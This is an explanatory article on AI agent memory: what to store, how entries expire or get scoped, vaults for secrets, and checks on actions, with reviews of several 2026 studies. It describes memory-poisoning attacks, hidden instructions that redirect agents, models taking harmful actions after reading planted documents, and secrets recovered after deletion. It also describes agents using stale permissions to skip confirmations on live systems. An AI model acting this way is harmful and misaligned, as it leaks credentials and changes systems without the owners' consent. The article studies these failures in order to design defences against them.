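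Screening the entries doesn't help when the mistake is in the request, as when the developer asks the agent to change a timeout "in the operations team's repository" after the configuration has moved. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accept such outdated assumptions and struggle to see when one change should cast doubt on related memories. *PACMI* is designed for both problems. It checks the request for outdated assumptions before the agent answers, and it follows the links between memories, so that moving the configuration also casts doubt on a note about how to edit it.

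### Warnings about origin

A simpler measure is to tell the agent where a memory came from. The best-known figure on its effect comes from *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a conference abstract by Shub Argha, head of forward deployed engineering at the software company Arcade.dev. The software adds a preamble to stored context warning that another agent wrote it and that it may be stale. Argha reports that these warnings cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3% in controlled testing.

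The abstract doesn't name the models, give the number of tests or define contamination, so it is hard to tell how far the result would apply to the billing example. There, a general "may be stale" warning on every entry wouldn't tell the agent which ones are stale, and Nakayashiki's agents made no better use of actual dates. Argha pairs the warning with more specific information, including who wrote an entry, when it was written and hashes of the files it relied on, but acknowledges that some kinds of attack still get through.

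AAIF calls the drop to 33.3% a large improvement and "a terrible security boundary". It argues that a memory can be good enough to help write an explanation but not to authorise a change to a live system. By that reasoning, an agent could use an unverified note about where the configuration is, since a wrong note would waste a few minutes of searching, but it should ask the developer before acting on an unverified note about confirmations.

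## Third view: give every memory a lifetime and a scope

Suppose the developer stops for dinner at six with the bug half fixed and opens a new session at eight. TOKEN-A still works and the agent is returning to the same sandbox, so the new session needs both the token and the permission to skip confirmations. If a filter discarded them, the developer has to supply them again. If the agent saved them as ordinary facts, they will still be in memory tomorrow, when the token has expired and the agent is deploying to the live system.

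On the third view, an agent needs more options than storing or discarding information, because it has to follow temporary context now and ignore it later. Zhao and colleagues argue that memory should therefore separate information by how long it should influence the agent. In a text-based store, this means labeling each entry with its lifetime and its scope (the user, project, environment or task it applies to).

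The agent labels each memory with a lifetime and a scope while "until midnight" and "because this is a sandbox" are still in its context window. The software enforces the label later, when it can look up the time and the environment. It helps that comparing two dates doesn't require a model's judgment, because models in one of Panthi and colleagues' tests used nearly every fact whose stated end month had passed.

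### Two stores and a rule for promotion

The simplest version keeps the current job's notes apart from lasting facts. Mem0 recommends two identifiers, `user_id` for lasting facts about a person and `run_id` for temporary context. In the billing example, the token and the permission would go under that afternoon's `run_id`. The session at eight could reuse it, and the next day's deployment would get a new one.

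Deciding what should move into the lasting store is harder. *Your Agent's Memory Should Expire by Default*, an essay on agent design, proposes giving most new memories a lease. The lease would last minutes to hours for task state, days to weeks for workflow observations, and longer for preferences. An entry could become permanent if the agent observes the same fact in several runs, a trusted system confirms it, a person explicitly corrects or approves it, or the agent reuses it without contradiction.

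These conditions work for the configuration's location, which the agent can confirm by opening the repository. They are risky for the permission, which might meet two of them by evening, because the developer stated it explicitly and the agent could reuse it all afternoon without trouble. Repeated observation isn't much safer, because a re-saving loop can produce hundreds of copies of one mistake. For permissions, the developer should have to approve the entry as a lasting rule, not just confirm that it was correct that afternoon.

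Separating the two kinds of instruction also protects the lasting ones. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this within single conversations in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*. A small classifier picks out standing instructions such as "Keep all future answers under 200 words", and the software shows them to the model at every turn. A one-off request such as "Summarize this article in 200 words" stays with the rest of the conversation, which the software retrieves only when it seems relevant. Removing the store of standing instructions cut the score for following them from 8.18 to 1.95. But the published method only adds to that store, so if the classifier mistook "skip the confirmations" for a standing instruction, that instruction would stay there for the rest of the conversation.

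### Expiry dates

An expiry date sets when the software stops returning an entry. Mem0's documentation page *memory expiration* describes a calendar date with no time of day. Mem0 keeps the memory visible until that day ends in UTC.

This is awkward for a token that expires at midnight. For a developer in California, midnight at the end of 3 December is 8 am UTC on 4 December. With an expiry date of 3 December, Mem0 would hide the token at 4 pm local time, eight hours before it stops working. With a date of 4 December, the token would remain visible until 4 pm local time on 4 December.

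Other formats allow an exact expiry time. The memory record in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* accepts either a timestamp or a time to live, which is how long the memory lasts before it expires. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory systems, has a field that specifies expiry in milliseconds. But expiry is optional in all three designs, and Mem0 and Google Cloud keep a memory indefinitely if nobody sets an expiry.

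If Mem0 can't parse a memory's expiration date, it treats the memory as still valid, so that a typo doesn't make it disappear. This default makes sense for a memory of the configuration's location. The opposite default would be safer for a permission, because an agent that loses one only has to ask the developer again.

Expiry doesn't always remove the text, either. Mem0 keeps expired memories in storage, hides them from ordinary searches and returns them on request. This may help an investigator, but TOKEN-A would remain readable in the store after midnight.

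Some credentials include their own expiry time. A JSON Web Token, a common format for access tokens, usually has an `exp` field that software can read without a model. If TOKEN-A used this format, the memory software could copy the exact time into the label even if the model omitted it. A token that is only a random string has no such field. The field also doesn't help much when a developer issues a year-long key for one afternoon's work, although shorter credential lifetimes would reduce that mismatch.

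### Scope tags

The permission ends when the agent leaves the sandbox, so a scope tag can enforce its limit but an expiry time can't. Google Cloud's record requires a scope, a set of names and values that the developer chooses and nobody can change once the memory exists. If a team saved the permission under `project: billing` and `environment: sandbox`, a lookup for the live environment wouldn't return it.

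The tag has to name the environment as well as the user, because the same developer works in the sandbox and on the live system. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* emphasises keeping each identity's memories separate, which prevents one customer's details from reaching another but would not separate one developer's memories by environment. The software also has to get the current environment from something more reliable than the agent's own notes. Otherwise a stale note reading "we are in the sandbox" could enable the permission.

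Setting the scope at the start also guards against it widening later. If the software merges the sandbox permission with a note about deployments in general, the combined entry might apply everywhere. Ding and colleagues list "scope non-expansion" among five properties that a memory system should preserve as it handles stored information.

### When a fact was true

Most memory systems record when they saved an entry, but that date doesn't show how long the entry stays true. *Time and Space* (2026) distinguishes a timestamp, which describes the memory, from a validity interval, which describes the fact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when a later entry replaced it. After an unwanted deployment, an investigator could use these times to check whether the agent's permission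 to deploy had already ended and whether the memory store had recorded that by then.

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this kind. Zep stores facts as links between people and things, each with four timestamps, and uses the date of a message to turn phrases like "next Thursday" into calendar dates. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related facts. If two facts contradict each other over overlapping periods, Zep marks the older one as ending when the newer one begins and keeps it as history.

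If the operations team moves the configuration in March, this gives the right result. A temporary exception is harder to handle. Suppose Zep holds the rule "Ask before changing anything on a server", with no end date. At 2 pm the developer says to skip confirmations, and Zep records that this lasts until 6 pm. If the model flags the exception as contradicting the rule, the rule ends at 2 pm and the exception ends at 6 pm. After 6 pm the history is complete, but the agent has no current rule about confirmations. The software would have to suspend the rule during the exception and restore it afterwards.

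Someone also has to fill in the end of the interval. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the application supplies the start, usually the time of the conversation, and an empty end means the fact still holds. A temporary fact stored without an end date therefore looks the same as a permanent one.

*StaleBench* (2026) found that closing old entries automatically removes contradictions only where the system recognises two entries as versions of the same fact and receives them in order. For example, a system might not connect "The staging token is TOKEN-A" with "Use TOKEN-B for the test server", and would then keep both as current.

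### The billing session with labels

With a lifetime and a scope on each entry, the afternoon could produce these records:

```
Configuration: it is in the operations team's repository.
  Scope: billing service
  Ends:  no set date

Token: the staging token is TOKEN-A.
  Scope: billing service, staging server
  Ends:  midnight, 3 December

Permission: skip confirmations.
  Suspends: "Ask before changing anything on a server"
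  Scope: billing sandbox
  Ends:  when the agent leaves the sandbox
```

The software would then return different entries at different times:

| Entry | 11 pm, still debugging in the sandbox | 9 am, deploying to the live service |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Returned | Returned |
| Token | Returned | Withheld, because it has expired |
| Permission | Returned | Withheld, because the agent has left the sandbox |
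| Standing rule about asking | Suspended | Returned |

If the developer had switched to the live service at 11 pm, the software would have withheld the permission then too. Without the link to the standing rule, the agent would have received both "ask" and "skip" at 11 pm and had to guess which one applied.

The labels still involve a choice the developer never made explicitly. If the developer opens a new sandbox the next morning, this permission has already ended, so the agent asks again. Perhaps the developer meant the permission to cover every sandbox, but the narrower reading seems the better guess, because if it is wrong, the developer loses a few seconds answering again. Storing the token at all is more debatable, because anyone who can open the store before midnight can use it.

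### LifeFuse-Mem

Labels like these need separate entries, and the small matrix in δ-mem has none because each new piece of text changes the same numbers. Zhao and colleagues designed LifeFuse-Mem, published in September 2026, for this type of memory. As in the billing example, their agent should skip confirmations for one debugging session and then go back to asking. If the standing rule and the exception are stored in the same numbers, writing the exception can erase the rule, which is how temporary overwrite happens in this type of memory.

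LifeFuse-Mem divides the matrix's eight rows into four stable rows for lasting information and four changeable rows. It first applies a learned rotation to the memory's coordinates, so that training can determine what each half represents. A small component called the router then reads each word or word fragment of the incoming text and produces a number $\rho_t$ between 0 and 1. A high number means that the text probably belongs to something lasting. The router controls how strongly the text changes the stable rows:

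$$\text{write strength} = \begin{cases} \beta_t & \text{for changeable rows} \\ \rho_t\,\beta_t & \text{for stable rows} \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the ordinary write strength from δ-mem. Suppose it is 0.4 and the router gives "skip the confirmations" a score of 0.05. The write strength is then 0.4 in the changeable rows but only 0.02 in the stable rows, so the old policy there stays almost intact. The router learns from examples labeled permanent or temporary.

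To test this, the researchers built 1,000 episodes with two phases. In phase A, the model reads lasting facts about two entities. In phase B, it reads temporary facts over four rounds that give conflicting values for some of the same attributes. Both phases also include irrelevant facts. When questioned later, the model should give the phase A value for a lasting fact and the phase B value for the temporary situation.

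A wrong answer at the end doesn't prove temporary overwrite, because the model may never have learned the lasting fact. The researchers therefore measured retention only over conflicting facts that the model answered correctly after phase A:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[A_i = 1 \text{ and } R_i = 1]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[A_i = 1]}$$

$A_i$ is 1 if the model gave the right answer for fact $i$ after phase A, and $R_i$ is 1 if it still gave that answer after phase B. A model that learned 200 of 1,000 facts and kept 120 of them would have a retention of 60%, even though those 120 facts are only 12% of the full set.

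LifeFuse-Mem also relies on a copy of the matrix, saved at the end of phase A, to answer questions about lasting facts. It scores each possible answer once with that copy and once with a mixed matrix, which combines the copy's stable rows with the changeable rows from the end of phase B. The first score counts for 70% and the second for 30%. For a question about a temporary fact, it uses the current matrix.

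| Memory | Retention, Qwen3-4B | Overall accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Retention, SmolLM3-3B | Overall accuracy, SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-mem | 57.72% | 19.32% | 60.27% | 19.95% |
| LifeFuse-Mem | 63.71% | 20.12% | 69.39% | 19.65% |
| LifeFuse-Mem trained without lifetime labels | 58.68% | 19.88% | 59.45% | 19.62% |

The overall accuracy in this table covers all the questions about lasting facts, including those the model never learned.

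Most of the gain in retention depends on the lifetime labels. Without them in training, LifeFuse-Mem does about as well as δ-mem, whereas removing the stable rows lowers retention by only about one percentage point. The comparison with δ-mem also makes the gain look largest, because δ-mem had the lowest retention of the three alternatives on both models. On Qwen3-4B, a method called LoRA-Mem retained 61.03% without treating lifetimes specially.

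The overall accuracy of about 20% is a bigger problem, because random guessing would do about as well on questions where the two phases conflict, since the model chooses among five candidate answers. Some of the facts counted as learned may have been lucky guesses, and higher retention may partly mean that the model repeats its guesses more consistently. The experiment shows that labels make answers more stable under conflicting information, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent would remember its policy on confirmations.

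Better accuracy would not fix the central weakness, which is that the researchers supplied the labels. They marked the training examples as permanent or temporary, and during the test they told the software where phase A ended and which kind of question it was answering. In the billing example, someone would have to tell it that "skip the confirmations" began a temporary phase, then tell it the next morning that the deployment called for the lasting rule. A text-based system with that information could enforce the limit with an ordinary label. Zhao and colleagues leave inferring lifetimes from unlabelled conversations to future work.

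### Inferring the label

Models can also supply the labels. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) describes a system in which a model places each fact in one of eleven categories, extracts any date attached to it, and writes a key naming its subject and attribute. Ordinary code then applies the rules for that category. For example, travel arrangements expire after the event, while a deadline becomes more prominent as it approaches. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" does not.

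The system passed 88% of questions about expired arrangements, compared with 65% for Mem0. Mullick and Tüzün based their test on faults they had seen in Mem0 and a similar system, which gives their design an advantage. The system also beat Mem0 on 280 questions from BEAM, which other researchers had built, with 131 correct answers to Mem0's 92.

Most of the benefit came from the basic labels. When Mullick and Tüzün removed the categories and kept only the keys, expiry dates and marks for withdrawn facts, the share of correct answers on their own test hardly changed. The full system did cut the share of questions that got an invented answer from 24.2% to 12.0%, largely by declining to answer more often. A team that wants to stop an agent from using old tokens would probably gain more from a reliable date field than from an elaborate classification.

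The system had much more trouble noticing that something had ended. Of 40 scripted cases in which a user explicitly withdrew an earlier statement, it detected 19 and cleanly suppressed the old information in only 2. A developer who moves from the sandbox to the live system may not give even that signal.

Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, use a gradual decline instead of a fixed end. A model estimates how perishable each memory is, $\pi$, and how long it should be useful, $\tau$. Its value $U$ then falls from a starting value $V$ as its age $t$ increases:

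$$U = V e^{-\pi t/\tau}$$

A decay curve is a poor fit for TOKEN-A, because a token or permission needs a definite end. Suppose the developer pastes the token at 2 pm and the model assigns it a perishability of 0.9 and a useful life of ten hours. By 11 pm its value has fallen to 44% of the original, although the token still works. At 9 am the value is still 18%, although the token is useless. A curve suits information that gradually becomes less reliable.

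The curve also didn't improve ordinary accuracy much. On the researchers' own test, their method scored 37.1%, compared with 37.5% for a system that faded every memory at the same rate. They emphasise another measure, of how well accuracy holds up over untested lengths of time. They interpret a higher number on this measure as better, but their formula gives a higher number when accuracy over those lengths drops. In a separate comparison, telling a model how old each memory was and how quickly different types of memory go out of date raised its accuracy from 62.7% to 67.2%.

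*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested more directly whether models can recognise a one-off instruction. A model was given a piece of information and a later task, and had to choose whether to save the information permanently, use it only in its current context, check an outside source or ask the user. For example, "Use APA for this report" should not affect an unrelated report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in 81% of 70 invented cases when it named the action, but in only 53% when it had to call a tool. The instructions also differed between these two conditions, so the tool format may not explain the whole drop.

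On 36 cases drawn from real conversations, none of the four small local models got more than half right. Always answering "current context only" would have scored 58%. Li and colleagues didn't test Claude on these cases, and larger models would probably do better. But every model in the study could see the later task before deciding, whereas an agent labeling "skip the confirmations" in the afternoon can't see the next day's deployment.

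### Expiring too late or too early

An agent will keep using outdated context if a memory's lifetime is too long, and will forget something it still needs if the lifetime is too short. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found both errors in existing designs. Agents that store everything lose few facts but tend to answer with outdated versions. Agents that rewrite their memory to fit a fixed size can track the latest value but lose facts that never changed.

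Mullick and Tüzün measured how wrongly retiring entries affects accuracy. On 70 BEAM questions about updated information, their system answered 33 correctly with its lifetime rules on and 43 with them off. Most of the difference came from keys that were too broad, which caused the system to retire the entry containing the current value. In the billing example, if the key were just "billing token", the system could retire the live service's token when the developer supplied one for staging.

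Age and disuse can mislead in the same way. Copilot deletes entries unused for 28 days, so it would remove a note about the year-end billing run long before anyone needed it again. Bhandari and colleagues warn that a system could silently drop medical, financial or safety information because a model had labelled it short-lived. They recommend treating the model's estimate as advice and setting an explicit policy before deleting anything sensitive.

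The default lifetime should also depend on whether the entry is a permission or a restriction. If a permission expires too early, the agent asks an unnecessary question, but if the agent loses a restriction such as "never deploy during the month-end run", it may interrupt the next run. So it seems sensible to let permissions expire unless the developer extends them, and to keep restrictions until someone withdraws them.

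A logging convention in an experimental branch is better labeled with the branch's name than with an expiry date. The software can return the convention while the agent works on that branch, and after a merge the agent can check whether the main code uses it.

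## Fourth view: keep secrets and permissions out of memory

Filters, checks and labels all sometimes fail. A scanner misses "The staging password is sunshine", a model drops the words "because this is a sandbox", or a wrong date leaves a token available for an extra day. Such a mistake wastes a few minutes when the entry is a logging convention, but one leaked password can give someone access to a customer database. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the credentials that pass through an agent's context window. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 credentials reaches memory is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

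On the fourth view, memory should never hold anything dangerous for someone to read or for the agent to obey. Secrets belong in a vault, and permissions belong in software that checks each action before it happens. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on instructions to make a model keep a secret, because the model "cannot be trusted as an enforcement point". If a secret such as TOKEN-A never enters the context window, the model doesn't have to judge whether it is temporary.

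### From one paste to many copies

Kenney and colleagues divide the exposure of a credential into five stages:

1. Introduction: someone puts a reusable secret where the model can read it, as the developer does by pasting TOKEN-A into the conversation.
2. Propagation: software copies the secret into the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
3. Trigger: something leads the agent to reveal or misuse the secret. This can be an attack, such as instructions hidden in a document, but an ordinary model error is enough.
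4. Execution: the secret authorizes an action, which may include deleting or publishing data if the token allows it.
5. Persistence: a long-lived token keeps working outside the agent, even after the session has ended.

Durable memory is only one of the places the secret is copied to in the second stage, so even a perfect memory filter would leave TOKEN-A in the transcript and the logs. If the secret never enters the model's context or any place the agent can read, most of those copies are never made, and the first two stages largely disappear. The fourth and fifth stages remain, because an agent that has never seen a password can still use an authorized connection to delete a database.

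### How a vault works

A vault is a protected store of credentials that software outside the model uses on the agent's behalf. In the billing example, it would work like this:

1. The developer saves TOKEN-A in the vault with the staging server's address and names the connection `billing-staging`.
2. The agent receives a list of connection names, without the secrets.
3. To deploy, the agent sends a request that names `billing-staging` and contains no token.
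4. Trusted software outside the agent's environment adds the token if the request is going to the address on record.
5. The server checks the token as usual, and its reply goes back to the agent.

The agent can save the name `billing-staging` in its notes, because the name alone doesn't give access to anything. The name also stays correct when someone replaces the token. But the reply in the last step could leak the token into the context window if the staging server repeats it in an error message.

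Vaults for agents are already in commercial use. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, the agent's code gets a placeholder instead of the secret, and a network proxy swaps in the real value for approved destinations. A deployment script that needs a token can therefore run unchanged, and if the agent saves the script, it saves only the placeholder. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a service that also renews expiring access tokens. Anthropic sends each renewal request itself, to an address that nobody can change after the credential is created.

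Storing a secret in a vault doesn't help if other software copies it into the agent's environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can read any secret placed there. Even OpenAI's recommended setup leaves one key readable, although that key can only connect environments to the service. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an alternative to a vault in a healthcare deployment, where an audit had found credentials scattered across start-up scripts and configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. The new design gives every credential to a separate program running beside the agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through that program but can't take the keys. The program also limits where requests can go and how many the agent can send.

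A vault also puts many secrets in one place, so a break-in could expose far more than a leak of one agent's notes. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to its stored secrets and advised affected users to replace their credentials. But a company can guard and monitor one vault more easily than hundreds of memory files, and after a break-in it has a list of what to replace.

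### Sixteen probes of one vault

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI and tested their company's product, Corvic Security Vault, in their own account. They ran code in the environment where an agent's code would run, gave it one connection at a time and looked for the credential. All 16 probes gave the result the researchers had specified in advance.

With the GitHub connection, the code sent a request without a credential, and GitHub answered as if to a logged-in user, so the vault had added the credential on the way. The code couldn't find the credential in its environment variables, in 12 files where credentials often sit, or in its own copy of the request. It then contacted three services that send back whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, which suggests the vault doesn't attach a GitHub credential to requests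 for other sites. The successful GitHub call rules out a lack of network access as the reason nothing leaked.

The other connection, to an economic data service called FRED, didn't work. The vault put the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so it returned a missing-key error. The researchers scored working connections separately from security, so this failure doesn't count against the 16. The failure leaked nothing, but a developer who needs the data might respond by pasting the key into the conversation.

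Sixteen probes of one product can show that the basic mechanism works, but not how well it withstands a determined attacker. The researchers didn't test what happens when an approved server redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker has taken over an approved server.

They also rated eight threats with and without the vault. Each score multiplies a rating for likelihood by a rating for impact, both from 1 to 5. These are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. Five of the eight were:

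| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent's code finds a credential | 20 | 4 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Hidden instructions redirect the agent | 25 | 12 |
| The connection allows too much | 20 | 15 |

Kenney and colleagues say the last two threats change least. The score for a connection that allows too much barely falls, because a token that can delete data can still do so when a vault holds it. The score for hidden instructions falls by about half, a larger share than for a misconfigured connection (from 9 to 6), but it remains the second highest. Hidden instructions affect what the agent decides to do, and the vault carries out the decision.

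The drop from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets looks optimistic because none of the probes tested whether people stop pasting keys once they have a vault.

### Credentials that stop working

If a token does end up in memory, the harm depends on how long it works and what it gives access to. A static key (one that stays the same until someone changes it) is the worst case. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), anyone with a copy of such a key can use it, and the server can't tell them from the intended agent. The key also can't be tied to a particular task or period.

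A vault can instead issue a new credential for each job. In a design from HashiCorp, which sells vault software, the model decides which tool to use, and a separate tool server obtains a short-lived credential with limited access, which the model never handles. If TOKEN-A works from 2 pm until midnight, someone who copies it at 2 pm has ten hours to use it. A ten-minute credential would have expired before the developer's next session, even if an agent had written it into the project's files. The server enforces this limit, so it holds even when the memory software has the wrong expiry date or none.

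*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker, a program that sits between agents and their tools and issues a new token each time a task passes from one agent to another. Each token allows only what the next part of the task requires and works only for the agent that receives it, so a copy in another agent's memory is useless. Revoking a token also cancels the tokens that the broker derived from it.

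Automatic renewal can extend access past the time limit. If the vault keeps renewing the token for `billing-staging`, the agent will still have access the next morning and the next month. The developer's "until midnight" limit then has to apply to the connection as well as the token.

### Checking the action

Keeping TOKEN-A out of memory doesn't keep the permission out. If the notes contain "The user wants confirmations skipped", the agent can try to deploy to the live service without asking, and the vault will supply a valid credential. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, describes the same gap in OAuth 2.1, a widely used protocol for granting access. The protocol checks that a token is valid and covers the right kind of access, but an attacker can still trick the agent into using it on the wrong target.

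The rule about confirmations therefore belongs in software that sees each proposed action. For the billing service, the settings might be:

```
billing-staging: deploy without asking until 6 pm, 3 December
billing-live:    ask the developer before every change
```

The agent can't edit these settings, and its notes don't affect them. If it tries to deploy to the live service with `--yes` the next morning, the software holds the command until the developer approves it. Lin and colleagues treat granting permission as a separate decision from choosing memories, since an old policy can be relevant to a question without authorizing anything.

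Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring approval for actions such as deletions, payments, bulk exports and changes to live systems. Approvals also need time limits, and they should record the kind of action allowed without copying the command, since saved commands could expose passwords, as Claude Code's saved approvals did.

### Where a memory came from

An action check can also examine the memories behind a request. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that digitally signs every memory entry. The signature identifies who wrote the entry and no longer matches if somebody changes the entry. The system also records which earlier entries the model was reading when it wrote a new one. If an untrusted web page strongly influenced the new entry, that entry counts as untrusted too, however many times the agent rewords it. The agent can still use it in ordinary answers, but the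 system blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

Ouyang and Hou tested this on three kinds of memory poisoning. In the first, an attacker plants an entry without a valid signature. In the second, a harmful entry arrives through a channel the agent accepts, so it carries the agent's own signature. In the third, the agent reads planted text and writes a harmful summary itself.

| Protection | Unsigned entry | Entry with the agent's signature | Agent's own summary |
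|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and recorded ancestry | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

This test used scripted attacks and a scripted agent, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would stop a real attack. A smaller test used live models and a planted document that the agent summarized in one session and recalled in the next. Without protection, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither did so in any trial. GPT-5.2 never took the action even without protection.

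Recorded ancestry would help less with the billing permission, because MemLineage classes anything the user types as trusted. The developer typed "Skip the confirmations", so a signed note of it would pass the ancestry check the next morning, even though the agent would be using it at a different time and place.

Another part of the design fits this case better. A rule can list the sources that may authorize each sensitive detail of an action. When an agent sends money, for example, the recipient may come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside to-do item. A team could write a similar rule for the `--yes` flag, so that only a request in the current session could authorize it and a stored permission would have no effect, whoever gave it.

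### Deleting a stored secret

The fourth view is more compelling because a team can't always delete a secret that got through. Deletion can work when the memory consists of separate notes that nothing else has copied, but it often fails when software has already used the entry to write a summary.

Chen and colleagues, who measured how readily agents repeat stored tokens, also tested deletion on 50 sets of conversations. When the software kept key facts as well as the original messages, deleting only the message made no clear difference. Questions still recovered the token in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 21% and 20% with no deletion. The rates were this low only because most tokens had never been included in the key facts. Rewriting the summary from cleaned text, removing it, or replacing the token with a placeholder each reduced recovery to zero.

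*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) includes a control to rule out lucky guesses. The researchers gave one agent an invented secret code, let the software build a summary, and deleted the original record. A second agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. Each agent was then asked for the code in a single direct question. The first agent, running the small model Qwen2.5-7B, gave it in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar names and wording. The second agent never gave it. The software built the summary by joining the old records together, so the code was certain to survive in it. The experiment therefore measures how often an agent reveals information left behind by an incomplete deletion, but doesn't show how often real summaries would retain a secret.

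Searching memory for the exact secret isn't enough either. In another test, the researchers stored the parts of each code in separate records, along with the public rule for joining them. No record contained the complete code, yet three small models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, no model produced the whole code, but they still revealed the remaining parts most of the time. A database login could remain recoverable in the same way if one note holds the username, another the password and a third the server's address.

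An agent can also save a recovered secret again, as in the re-saving loop that turns one mistake into many entries. Among 76 cases in which Qwen had revealed a code after deletion, a fresh session revealed it again in 64 when the agent had saved nothing new. When the agent had been free to save the code, a fresh session revealed it in all 76. A filter that blocked exact copies prevented the new entry but left the summary in place, so the code was still revealed in 64 cases. The other two models showed no consistent increase when free to save.

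Even checking that a deletion worked can go wrong. In one set of tests, the model Mistral included the secret in 77 of 104 replies, but the scoring software recorded no recoveries because the answers were in the wrong format. A team that relied on that score would conclude that the secret was gone.

### Tracing every copy

Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery to zero by removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record. This worked because their software tracked the sources of every entry. *Stashbird* (2026) applies the idea to a memory that stores facts as a network. When a user deletes a conversation, the software removes only the facts that depended entirely on it. It keeps the affected summaries out of searches until it has rewritten them.

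Many memory systems don't go this far. Ding and colleagues found that the most common form of forgetting is decay, which lowers an old entry's ranking but still lets a matching query retrieve it. Tools that let users delete an entry usually remove only the visible entry and leave summaries made from it in place.

Thorough deletion can also destroy useful memories. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that makes everything derived from a deleted message unreadable. When a model had summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories, because each summary depended on everything in its session. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 before the system rebuilt anything. When the model had summarized four messages at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell from 31.8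 to 30.7. Systems that will need to delete messages should therefore summarize only a few at a time.

### Revoking it instead

Revoking a credential removes the need to find every copy. Once the staging server stops accepting TOKEN-A, the string may remain in a summary, a log and a colleague's script, but it no longer grants access. This is why GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells users to revoke or replace a leaked secret first and says this may be enough. Rewriting a project's history doesn't remove the secret from other people's copies, and a colleague with an old copy can put it back by accident.

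The same reasoning applies to permissions. If only the action check can authorize a deployment, changing one setting revokes the permission, even if copies of "skip confirmations" remain in memory. Deleting the permission from memory would mean finding each note, summary and saved command that contains it.

Revoking a leaked key may interrupt every other service that uses it. Someone also has to notice the leak first, which is one reason to prefer credentials that expire automatically. Revocation doesn't undo what someone has already done with the key. Home addresses and medical details can't be revoked at all, so personal information in memory still needs thorough deletion.

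### The billing session with a vault

If the team has set up `billing-staging` before the afternoon begins, the developer doesn't paste TOKEN-A. The agent uses the connection by name, and the developer sets the sandbox's permissions to skip confirmations until 6 pm. When the agent writes its notes, only the configuration's location and perhaps the connection's name are worth saving.

If the agent also writes the note "The user wants confirmations skipped", the permission software blocks the next morning's live deployment until the developer answers one question. The note is still wrong and will probably cause the same interruption again, but it can't cause a change to the live service by itself.

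A vault wouldn't stop the agent from recording the wrong location for the configuration or turning a one-off request for bullet points into a permanent preference. These entries are neither secrets nor permissions. Blocking all entries of these kinds would also keep out the correct facts and real preferences that make memory useful.

The developer's cooperation is the hardest part to guarantee. TOKEN-A is a temporary token for a test server, and a developer may think setting up a connection for it is more trouble than it's worth when pasting it takes two seconds. Kenney and colleagues recommend detecting credentials as people type them and offering to create a connection with one click. That would help with keys in a recognizable format, but a password typed in an ordinary sentence may still enter the context window. Keeping it out of memory would then again depend on redaction and on the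 model that writes the notes.

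## Whether the writer or the reader judges better

The four views differ on whether an agent can tell, when it saves something, how long the information will hold and which later tasks it will matter for. They also differ on whether the model can ignore an old entry that no longer applies when it appears in a later session. Filtering before storage and attaching a lifetime both depend on the first ability, while storing broadly depends on the second. Keeping secrets and permissions out of memory makes most sense if agents do badly at both.

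### When the bad entries are false

Zahn and Chana made the most direct comparison. They tested their gate, which scores each item by its source and novelty before storing it, against a model that screens entries when it reads them. The smallest test used 10 correct facts and 40 misleading statements worded to resemble the questions. The read-time method stored all 50. A search then fetched eight entries for each question, and Claude Sonnet rated each entry for relevance and correctness before answering.

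They repeated the comparison with facts from Wikipedia, claims from recent research papers, and invented figures for how strongly drugs bind to their targets. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Test | Misleading statements per fact | No filter | Filter before storing | Screen when reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 4 | 12.5% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Same design, one run | 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
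| Wikipedia | 4 | 84.9% | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| Wikipedia | 8 | 72.6% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Recent research papers | 8 | 45.2% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| Invented pharmacology | 8 | 32.0% | 96.6% | 80.2% |

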